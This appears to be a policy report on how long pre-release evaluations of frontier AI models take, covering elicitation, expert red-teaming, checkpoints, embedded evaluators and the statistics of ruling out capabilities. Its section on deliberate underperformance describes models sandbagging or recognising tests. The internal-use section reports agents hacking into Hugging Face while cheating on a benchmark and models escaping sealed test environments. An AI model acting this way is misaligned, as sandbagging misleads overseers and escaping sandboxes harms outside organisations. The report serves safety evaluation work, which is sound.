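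Both products are mostly for people who check on the work as it progresses, but nobody does this in METR's tasks. GPT-5 sometimes finished a task in Codex by offering to do more, even though there was no user. METR also had to rescore some correct answers that its scoring code had rejected because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

So an evaluator with a good general scaffold may gain little by spending weeks on another one, at least for software tasks. Assuming the same about biology would be risky, because a model might need specialised tools that no general scaffold includes.

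### Fine-tuning and hidden capabilities

Fine-tuning often takes the longest, because someone has to produce good training examples and the developer has to allow it. It is also the most direct way to look for a capability that a model has but doesn't show.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Roger, 2024) tested capability elicitation on models whose capabilities had been deliberately hidden. The models performed well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. Fine-tuning them on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden capability in full without the password.

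For a short task, an expert might write those demonstrations in a day. But if a task takes a person 100 hours, even one demonstration takes two and a half working weeks. If the model is better at the task than any person, there may be no good demonstration, and Roger warns that fine-tuning may be unreliable. The 2024 study tested models that a researcher had locked with a password, and a model that had learned to hide an ability for its own reasons might be harder to fine-tune.

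Attackers could afford some of these improvements too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, another older study, found that some changes made after training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. These changes may still take a long time to make, though.

### Were ten days enough for o1?

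METR couldn't confidently set an upper limit on the capabilities of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, partly because a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised its performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures also looked fixable.

This led to an argument online about whether ten days, roughly the time METR had access before the launch, should have been enough. One participant asked why the evaluators couldn't just run the model in their existing system. Others answered that evaluators have to find and fix spurious failures, and that a new kind of model may need new elicitation methods. One of them worried that if it takes weeks to learn how to test such a model, the warning may come too late.

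A METR researcher said a few months later, in a discussion of the full o1 model, that METR had defined spurious failures broadly and that a little effort had fixed only about half of them in earlier models. Fixing half can still raise a score a lot. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 tasks and 40 of the failures look spurious. If a few days' work turns half of those 40 into successes, the score rises from 40% to 60%.

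The same researcher noted that other people's scaffolds had substantially improved o1-preview's coding after the model's release. This supports METR's caution, since its first results had missed some of what the model could do.

Later evaluations suggest that much of this learning only has to happen once. METR built Triframe, one of its two main scaffolds, for o1-preview. It later used the same scaffold for GPT-5 and considers it suited to reasoning models in general. An evaluator who receives a slightly better reasoning model today doesn't have to start from almost nothing, as METR did in 2024.

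In November 2025, after about two weeks of testing, METR reached the firmer conclusion that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, then looked for reasons this might be too low. It tried other scaffolds, read many failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint, and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, which didn't change the conclusion.

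METR could accept some error because it thought the model was far from dangerous. It was asking whether OpenAI's models might soon speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on their own outside human control. Its pessimistic projection for the next six months was a time horizon of about 13 hours, which it considered too short for either. If the danger level had been four hours, the difference between 2 hours 42 minutes and 3 hours 28 minutes would have mattered a lot.

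So two weeks can be enough for a familiar kind of model that is well below the danger level, but the result doesn't show that two weeks would be enough for another model as unfamiliar as o1-preview was.

### What developers can do to save time

OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex. Each of these can shorten elicitation.

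A helpful-only version could save evaluators days of rewording questions to get around refusals.

Visible reasoning helps testers see why a model failed. Charnock and colleagues write that it can help distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a true limit on ability. If the reasoning shows that the model gave up because it looked for a file in the wrong folder, an engineer may be able to fix the problem in minutes. The same failure could look like a lack of skill to someone who saw only the final answer.

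The developer's own scaffold may help least. In METR's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated time horizon of less than an hour with Codex, far below its result with METR's scaffold, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. A guide could still save time by explaining how the model and its interface behave. For example, the interface METR used had no setting for requesting several responses at once. This made METR's scaffold use more tokens for each action, so METR raised its token limit to 32 million.

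Developers can also tell evaluators what they have already learned about eliciting a model's capabilities. OpenAI stated that it had shared with METR any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. This can spare an evaluator weeks of searching, but it means relying on the company whose model is being tested. METR had not independently verified OpenAI's statement.

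### Models that recognise tests or underperform on purpose

Extra attempts and tokens help little if a model is failing on purpose. Evaluators then have to work out whether it can't do a task or won't, which takes longer than fixing a bug because the model may behave differently whenever a task looks like a test. Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6 stalled for a similar reason, as the model's outputs kept mentioning that it might be in a test.

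To check whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was deliberately underperforming, METR examined the model's reasoning and compared its results with the long-term trend and with other benchmarks. OpenAI also assured METR that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR found no evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming, but said that this evidence was weak and that it was less confident than it would like to be.

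These checks depend on the model's reasoning being readable and honest. If a model stopped writing down its intentions, evaluators would lose their quickest check and might have to use fine-tuning or build more realistic tests instead. After evaluating GPT-5, METR (2025) wrote that extending its approach to rapidly improving models would take "considerable work".

Comparing a model's score with the trend is quick, but it works best for typical models. A model whose real capability is far above the trend would pass if it underperformed just enough to match it.

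### When to stop

METR's 2024 guidelines come closest to giving a stopping rule for staff effort. Evaluators improve the agent on a set of practice tasks and keep the real test tasks for later. They fix or adjust for every spurious failure. They also try to reduce failures that have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. They can stop when they have dealt with all major types of failure, or with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing.

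At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet done a full evaluation this way. The guidelines don't estimate how many days the process would take.

Rules for how much computing to use are more exact. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as almost flat if, at the token limit, the score is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They calculate this rate from the last doubling of tokens. A model that scored 60% with 25 million tokens and 61% with 50 million would be gaining 1 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so its curve would not qualify. On AISI's short hacking tasks, none of the ten models' curves qualified at 50 million tokens, so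 an evaluator following this rule would have had to continue testing with more tokens.

Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This usually falls at first as the token budget for each attempt grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to hopeless attempts. AISI and Irregular propose finding the budget where it is lowest, but a larger budget may reveal more of what the model can do. Suppose 100 attempts at $10 each produce 20 successes, so each success costs $50. If 100 attempts at $30 each produce 30 successes, each costs $100. A well-funded attacker might pay that, so an evaluator who stopped at $10 would underestimate the danger.

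AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimated success rate is precise or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% with no real effect on the scores. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success can matter most. But it doesn't check whether the scaffold is any good, so it might very precisely estimate a 2% success rate for a model that was given a bad prompt.

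A reasonable rule would probably combine several of these. Evaluators would fix the spurious failures they find, raise the token limit until the curve flattens, and then give someone new a few days to try to beat the score. They would also consider how close the model is to the danger level. Suppose a developer adds safeguards when a model scores 50%. If the model scores 10% and three more days of work add only one point, evaluators can probably stop safely, but if it scores 45%, they should continue.

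Nobody has agreed on such a rule, partly because people disagree about whether evaluators should match the efforts of a lone amateur or a well-funded group. Another reason is that a developer loses something with every week of delay, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a missed capability.

No one knows how much another week of elicitation usually raises a model's score. Evaluators could find out by saving their prompts and scaffold at the end of each day and later running every version on the same tasks. If scores stopped rising by day six for several different models, the case for stopping after two weeks would be much stronger.

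## How long expert red-teaming takes

Expert red-teamers look for dangerous uses of a model that existing test tasks don't cover. A specialist often spends only one to five working days with the model, but the whole campaign can last from a week to half a year. Much of the difference comes from part-time work and repeated testing as the developer changes the model.

### From recruitment to a second round

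The developer first has to find and contract specialists. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022, the month the model finished training and about seven months before its release. A developer can save some of this time by rehiring the same people. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI contracted 19 people with doctorates in biology for one campaign, and about half had already spent a lot of time red-teaming its earlier models.

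Some specialists also need clearance to handle what they may find. A transcript that explains how to grow a dangerous virus is dangerous, so the developer has to decide who may read it and where to keep it. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a purpose-built secure interface and says the work requires trusted partners and strong information security. Developers rarely publish how long these arrangements take.

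The experts and the developer then agree on what counts as dangerous. Anthropic's experts considered which information is harmful, how someone would combine it, and how accurate it would have to be. A single alarming answer may be of little use to an attacker who needs 20 correct ones. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets all 20 right only about 12% of the time. So the experts have to check whole sequences of answers, which takes much longer than spotting one bad reply.

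Experts also have to learn how to use the model. OpenAI found that specialists struggled to use the base version of GPT-4, before post-training, so the GPT-4 system card focuses on later versions.

The main probing begins only after that. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that specialists and language-model experts would need to spend at least 100 hours on a field. Its own biology project took more than 150 hours over six months, about six hours a week. These early figures are a poor guide to testing a current model. Anthropic's 2023 models only occasionally produced expert-level knowledge in most of the areas it studied, but experts probably have far more to check in a model that can use tools for hours.

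Afterwards, the experts write up their findings, and the developer may turn them into automated tests. If the developer also changes the model or its safeguards, some of the experts come back to test the new version. Red-teaming has no obvious stopping point. Anthropic wanted to run more experiments at the end of its project than at the start.

### What developers have reported

The table compares several efforts by number of people, calendar time and hours worked. The GPT-4 figures come from *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article on the model's testers. The figures for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its GPT-5 system card and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A dash means the source gives no figure.

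| Effort | People | Calendar time | Hours or days worked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | About 50 | Six months | 10–40 hours each | Murgia |
| Anthropic's biology project, 2023 | – | Six months | More than 150 hours in total | Anthropic |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | More than 100 | Early March to late June | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, Microsoft, 2025 | More than 70 | Several weeks | – | OpenAI |
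| GPT-5, biologists, 2025 | 19 | 10 days | About 380 hours in total | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, FAR.AI (a safety research group), 2025 | – | One week | 80 hours in total | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CAISI, 2025 | – | One-week window | At least 2–3 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, SecureBio, 2026 | – | 8 days, including test suites | – | OpenAI |

If 50 people each worked 10 to 40 hours during GPT-4's six months of red-teaming, they worked 500 to 2,000 hours altogether, and each could have finished their share in a week. At about $100 an hour, which is what most of the testers Murgia interviewed received, the work would have cost between $50,000 and $200,000. But spreading it over six months let them test successive versions, and people who tested the model for security risks told Murgia that its answers became considerably safer over that period.

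The work on GPT-4o was more clearly divided into rounds. Ten people began with early checkpoints, 30 tested versions with the first safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases. That makes 170 places, but only a little over 100 people took part, so some of them presumably worked in more than one phase. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, according to miclchen, and testing continued for about six weeks after that. The overlap was probably less serious than it sounds, because much of the work concerned the new voice feature, which OpenAI's system card still described as a "limited alpha" in August.

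For GPT-5, OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. CyberScoop, quoting the same system card, gave the total as more than 9,000 hours, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The average per person is about 12 hours using the lower figure and 22 using the higher one. Microsoft's experts tested several checkpoints, but they covered 18 kinds of harm, including emotional dependence on the model, so only part of their time went to dangerous capabilities. They also used software to run almost a million conversations, so their effort is hard to compare with a biologist's 20 hours.

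CAISI had much less time with Claude Opus 4.5. If its testers needed a day to get used to the model, two or three days of red-teaming would leave them one or two for serious probing. Its staff had probably tested earlier models, which would have helped.

SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays. It ran its test suites and held open-ended conversations with the model, but OpenAI doesn't report how SecureBio divided its time between them. SecureBio found strong scientific reasoning, including the ability to plan ambitious experiments. It remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards, which it didn't test systematically. OpenAI published the results two weeks later, and SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the released model, which differed slightly from the versions it had tested.

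### Whether more people can replace more days

A developer with the budget for 600 hours of expert time could hire ten people for two weeks at 30 hours a week, or sixty people for ten hours each.

Suppose a red-teaming budget of 600 hours is split evenly among either ten experts or sixty. If each expert needs five hours to learn the model and the interface, the group of ten spends 50 hours on this and has 550 left, or 55 hours of probing per person. The group of sixty spends 300 hours, half the budget, and has five hours of probing per person.

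Five hours is often too little to follow up a finding. An expert who gets a surprisingly good answer about keeping a virus stable might want to read the literature that evening, ask better questions the next day and then check whether the model can also explain the step that follows. Someone with only an hour left has to hand the work to a colleague, who first has to understand it. The 19 biologists who tested GPT-5 discussed their work and built on one another's discoveries in a shared channel, which probably reduced this problem.

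A larger group brings more varied expertise. If one specialist in twenty would think of a particular dangerous use, the chance that at least one member of the group thinks of it is about 40% with ten people (1 − 0.95^10) and about 95% with sixty. More time won't necessarily help the group of ten if none of them has worked in the relevant field.

Sixty people could also finish within two days if they were all free at once. That would suit a developer with a short access window, since it can recruit them before the model is ready. But the developer would have six times as many contracts to sign and people to clear, and its staff would have to read sixty reports. Some fields may not have sixty suitable experts, and adding people who know less wouldn't make up for the shortage.

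The developer could also combine the two plans. Thirty people could spend ten hours each, and the ten with the most promising leads could then continue for another 30 hours each. This also takes 600 hours, leaves 450 of them for probing, and gives about a 79% chance of including someone who thinks of the dangerous use. The work would take about seven working days instead of ten.

Adding more testers can make up for having fewer days, especially at the start, when the aim is to find out where the problems might be. It helps less later on, when one person needs to pursue the same problem for several days. There seems to be no published experiment that compares a larger team working for fewer days with a smaller team working for longer on the same model, so it is hard to say how much either arrangement loses in practice.

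### Capability and safeguards take different amounts of time

CAISI tested GPT-5.5's capabilities using a version with reduced refusals. SecureBio tested the model with the biological content filters switched off, but the model itself still refused so often on one set of tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions from those tasks. Once experts have established what a version of the model can do, they don't need to start again if its filters change.

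Testing the safeguards is more repetitive. The experts look for weaknesses, the developer fixes them, and the experts check whether the fixes work and whether they have caused new problems. With *r* rounds of probing that take *p* days each, and fixes that take *f* days between rounds, the total is

*r* × *p* + (*r* − 1) × *f*

Three four-day rounds of probing, with two days for fixes between rounds, take 16 working days. If each set of fixes takes ten days, the total is 32. Hiring enough people to halve the probing time would then save only six days, because the experts would still have to wait 20 days for the developer's fixes. Adjusting a filter may be quick, but retraining the model probably takes longer and could change its behaviour elsewhere.

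The UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.5 shows how much the later rounds of testing matter. Its experts needed six hours to develop a general method of getting past the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then made several changes, but the institute couldn't verify whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that these safeguards blocked every serious weakness that its other outside testers had found and verified.

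A developer may also release a model before finishing the fixes. Two outside groups spent two weeks testing whether hidden instructions in outside material could mislead GPT-5, and reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI dealt with some before the release and planned further work on others. When it published the system card, it was also still fixing a weakness that the UK institute had found. In such cases, the testing time before release doesn't include at least one round of testing.

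### When red-teamers find nothing

As with other tests, finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding something, because the team may have lacked the time or the right expertise.

The biologists' campaign on GPT-5 gives a rough idea of how rare important findings can be. They submitted 46 reports in about 380 hours, but OpenAI judged that only three contained information of practical use for developing a biological weapon, and says its monitoring would have blocked all three. That is an average of one finding every 127 hours. If findings like these turn up at a steady rate and independently of one another, a team that works for 40 hours has about a 73% chance of finding none. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 380 hours, as long as the whole campaign.

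The choice of experts also affects what they find. OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4 testers mostly had academic or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It said its way of recruiting them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind, and called the exercise "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". Experts may disagree about the same model. Anthropic described the conclusions of its red-teaming of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as "mixed", although some experts saw improvements in the model's knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation. A developer that had hired only two or three of these experts might have reached a much clearer conclusion than the evidence justified.

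Comparing a new model with an older one can give the developer useful information even when testers find nothing alarming in either. OpenAI asked 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to question GPT-5 and o3 side by side about planning violent attacks, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5's answers safer about 65% of the time. This kind of comparison wouldn't reveal a weakness that both models share and that nobody asked about.

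Developers could also measure how good a red team is at finding problems. They could give the team an older model in which other experts have found ten serious weaknesses, without telling the team what they are. If the team finds eight in a week, a week without findings on the new model is fairly reassuring. If it finds only two, the developer should probably give it more time or bring in other experts before drawing any conclusion.

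## Which testing can be done before the model is finished

Testers can do some of their work months before the model is finished, when no version of it exists yet, and much of the rest on a checkpoint. If enough of the work happens early, testing doesn't have to delay the release, as OpenAI and David Sacks have argued. But this only works if the model doesn't change much after the early tests.

### What can start early and what has to wait

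| Work | Before any version exists | On a checkpoint | On the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated suite | Build the tasks and try them on older models | Run the suite and repair faulty tasks | Run it again |
| Elicitation | Build a general scaffold | Fix spurious failures, find good prompts and token limits | Check that the same methods still work |
| Expert red-teaming | Recruit experts and get them clearance | Probe what the model can do | Recheck the most serious findings |
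| Human uplift trial | Design tasks, get approvals, recruit people | Run the trial, if the checkpoint arrives months ahead | Usually too late to start |
| Safeguards | Decide what they have to block | Test early versions | Test the exact set-up that users will get |

Developers and evaluators can also settle their contracts before the model is finished. Charnock and colleagues suggest following common standards to shorten negotiations, and having developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has standing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. These agreements should spare it from negotiating access from scratch for each new model.

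People who build the tasks early have to guess how good the next model will be, and may find when it arrives that it solves nearly all of them.

Safeguards are the hardest part to test early, because a developer can keep adjusting its filters until launch day. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. OpenAI had other outside testers check the fixes, but the public learned their results through OpenAI.

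### An invented schedule

Suppose an evaluator needs 3 working days to run its test suite, 15 for elicitation, 10 for expert red-teaming and 3 to write the report. Done one after another, these steps take 31 working days, or just over six weeks.

Separate teams could run the suite, do the elicitation and red-team the model at the same time. Elicitation, the longest of these jobs, takes 15 days and the report takes 3, so the evaluation would take 18 days. Elicitation and the report are the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Hiring more red-teamers wouldn't shorten it, because the report would still have to wait for elicitation.

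Suppose the developer provides a checkpoint 20 working days before the final model. All three teams can finish testing the checkpoint before the final model arrives. They then rerun the suite on the final model (3 days), recheck their main findings at the same time (2 days) and write the report (3 days), which takes 6 days in total.

If the final model behaves so differently that the evaluator has to redo the elicitation, 18 days of work remain. That is no faster than giving the three teams only the final model, although they would probably know better what to look for after working with the checkpoint.

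| Plan | Working days after the final model arrives |
|---|---|
| One job after another | 31 |
| Three teams at once, no checkpoint | 18 |
| Checkpoint 20 days early, small change afterwards | 6 |
| Checkpoint 20 days early, elicitation redone | 18 |

A developer with ten working days of other launch work left would lose no time to the 6-day test, but the 18-day test would delay the release by eight days. If one model in four needed the longer test, a quarter of the developer's releases would be more than a week late and the rest would be on time.

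A developer that has already announced a launch date has a reason to call any change to the model small, so it could agree with the evaluator beforehand how far the suite's score may move before they redo the elicitation. That limit would have to allow for chance. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. With one attempt at each task, two runs of the same model would differ by six points or more about 40% of the time. With six attempts at each, this would happen only about 4% of the time.

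### How much models change after a checkpoint

A checkpoint from before post-training can be a very poor guide to the released model, as METR found in its experiment with GPT-4. Later checkpoints can be much closer, as they seem to have been for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

Anthropic tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from an early one with little fine-tuning to the released model, according to the model's system card. Some versions did better on biological and chemical weapons and others on hacking or autonomy, so capabilities didn't rise steadily from one version to the next. A cautious developer could judge a model by the highest score that any version reached. This might overestimate the released model, but the developer would be less likely to miss an ability that the last version didn't show in testing and that users could bring out with better prompts.

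Evaluators have long wanted to test the final version of a model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that ARC, the organisation METR grew out of, would need to test the deployed version of GPT-4 and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities.

It also helps if evaluators can keep using the checkpoint after the developer has replaced it. Charnock and colleagues say this is important for repeating a test independently. If a score changes and the old version is gone, evaluators may not be able to tell whether the model changed or their own software did.

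These cases are too few to tell how often a late checkpoint misleads testers, so the "one model in four" above is only an illustration.

### Tests at intervals during training

Developers can also test a model several times during training, so that a dangerous capability is less likely to surprise them at the end. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had rules for this in the first versions of their safety frameworks. The rules used effective compute, which is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better methods.

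OpenAI's framework (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Anthropic's (2023) called for them after every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month interval for testing, to catch improvements from fine-tuning. All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so these numbers may not describe current practice.

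Suppose the last model a developer tested used one unit of effective compute, and the next will use 16 units at a steady rate over 80 days. It will reach 4 units on day 20 and 16 units on day 80, so a rule that requires a test at every fourfold increase would require tests on those two days. A doubling rule would add tests on days 10 and 40, but the developer still wouldn't test between day 40 and day 80.

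Post-training is another weak point of these rules because it can change a model a great deal with relatively little compute. A three-month time limit helps, but a company that releases a new model every ten weeks can release one before the limit is reached.

Automated suites are the natural choice for interval tests because software can rerun them in a few days. Ten days of red-teaming at each of the four points would take 40 working days, and much of what the red-teamers learned about the early versions might soon be out of date.

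### Use inside the company before release

METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before its public release is too late for some risks, because the company's own staff may already be using it for important work.

A developer needs secure test environments before it runs its first hacking exercise, however early that is. Two incidents in 2026 support this, and both happened during tests rather than public use. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. Anthropic's Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems.

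Companies also have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR has worked with four large developers to study what newly trained models could do inside a company before outsiders know they exist, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

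In the invented schedule, if staff start using the checkpoint on the day testers receive it, they will have used it for 26 working days by the time the report is ready. Starting tests early therefore helps the company meet its launch date but does much less to protect the company itself.

The developer could run the suite and test for dangerous actions by the model itself before staff use it widely, and finish testing for misuse by the public before release. This would delay internal use by at least a few days, and a company that relies on its newest model for research might resist that more than a short delay to a launch.

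### Evaluators who work inside the companies

An evaluator who already works inside a company, with clearance, equipment and knowledge of its systems, could start much earlier than 20 days before the final model is ready. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in such embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

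Anthropic seems to have come closer to this so far. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings.

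Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies also run a joint business group, which makes Accenture's independence harder to trust.

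In a separate project that began before the September promise, METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers, according to a co-founder's post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Evaluators inside a company may learn a lot before a release but be unable to show others the evidence for their conclusions.

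OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, far longer than it had with Claude Opus 4.6.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and can test checkpoints from that run.
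- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, with about eight more weeks intended for early 2027.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects focus on alignment and safeguards, so they probably won't shorten the tests for biological or hacking capabilities. But they cover models during training and internal use, the period METR was worried about.

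The assessors can see some of what OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that their access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

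Even evaluators working inside a company can run short of time. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site, later extended to six, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The researchers had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents less reliable than human researchers.

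### When one government has to wait for another

In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before its partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Anthropic said its Claude Mythos 5.1 model was available only to a set of US organisations, and it didn't give the model to AISI. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Mint doesn't say whether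 US agencies had finished reviewing it by then.

Suppose each government needs ten working days. If they test at the same time, both finish in ten days, but if one waits for the other, they need 20. In the invented schedule, both could still just finish before the final model arrived. But if the US government took another ten days to secure its systems, AISI could start only when the final model was ready, with six days left before the planned release. The developer would have to delay the release or give AISI less than the ten days it needs.

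There is a reasonable security argument for the request, since a model that is very good at hacking could expose weaknesses in American networks before anyone has fixed them. The second government might also work faster if it could read the first one's results. But if AISI finds something the Americans missed, the developer will learn of it later than if both had started together.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). It is less clear what order of testing the US government's own voluntary framework sets. CBS News reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

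### Time to act on a bad result

Early testing reveals some dangerous abilities sooner. If red-teamers find one on their eighth day with the checkpoint, the developer has 12 working days to respond before the final model is due, and 6 more before the report.

Early testing can't prevent delays from a problem that first appears in the final model. Suppose testing the final model takes six days, including a two-day recheck at the start. If the recheck finds a problem, the developer takes ten days to fix it, and the evaluator then needs six days to test the changed model, testing ends after 18 days. If the next recheck finds that the fix failed, another ten-day fix and two-day recheck add 12 days.

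Some responses take far longer than that. The filters that Righetti describes took months to develop, so a developer that learned it needed them by testing a checkpoint 20 days before the final model couldn't have them ready in time.

Transluce's second assessment at OpenAI is meant to cover how test results affect release decisions. It might show whether OpenAI leaves itself enough time to change its plans.

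A developer could keep ten working days free before every launch. It usually wouldn't need them, and a competitor might release a similar model first. But without that time, a tester who finds a serious problem in the last week has to ask for an unplanned delay.

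## How the required time depends on what the test must show

One confirmed success is enough to show that a model can break into a test server, so an evaluator may have an answer within a few hours. To show that the model can't do it, the evaluator has to keep trying and decide when to stop.

### One success against many failures

A confirmed success is strong evidence because a model without the ability would rarely produce one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this as a change in the odds. If a test would give a false success for only one in a hundred models that lack the ability, a success multiplies the odds that the tested model has it by about 100. A failure barely changes the odds if even a model with the ability would rarely succeed.

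The earlier formula for repeated failures also works in reverse. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

or roughly 3 ÷ *n*. No success in 30 attempts leaves a true rate of up to about 10% open, and no success in 300 leaves about 1%. The difference matters to someone worried about a persistent attacker. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting in at least once. At 1%, the chance is about 10%.

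The table shows how many failures in a row are needed to rule out a given success rate, and how long the attempts would take. The third column uses the invented suite from earlier, with four-hour attempts and 300 running at once. The last column assumes 17-hour attempts, about as long as a full attack on AISI's simulated network might take, with ten running at once.

| Success rate to rule out | Failures needed | Four-hour attempts, 300 at once | 17-hour attempts, ten at once |
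|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4 hours | 2 days |
| 1% | 299 | 4 hours | 3 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Under 2 days | 7 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 17 days | Almost 6 years |

So "ruling out" a capability could take an afternoon or several years, depending on how small a chance of success would still be worrying.

Developers don't always report enough for readers to do this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one published result from each of several developers. Anthropic counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. A report on Google's Gemini used the same rule with 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task's complexity. After five failures in a row, the model's success rate could still be as high as 45%, so zero successes in five attempts is much weaker evidence of a low success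 rate than zero in 30. If a developer reports "0%" without the number of attempts, readers can't tell how strong the evidence is.

How much a single success shows depends on the question. If the question is whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or only 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 prompts favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five. In a test for a dangerous capability, one success usually matters more, since someone only has to build a working weapon once.

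### What the calculation leaves out

The attempts have to be independent, and often they aren't. Thirty groups of ten similar tasks make 300 attempts, but a model that fails one task in a group will probably fail the others too. With even a weak correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 300 attempts count as only about 158 independent ones, under a standard correction that Kaur describes. The test then could not rule out a success rate of roughly 2%, instead of 1%.

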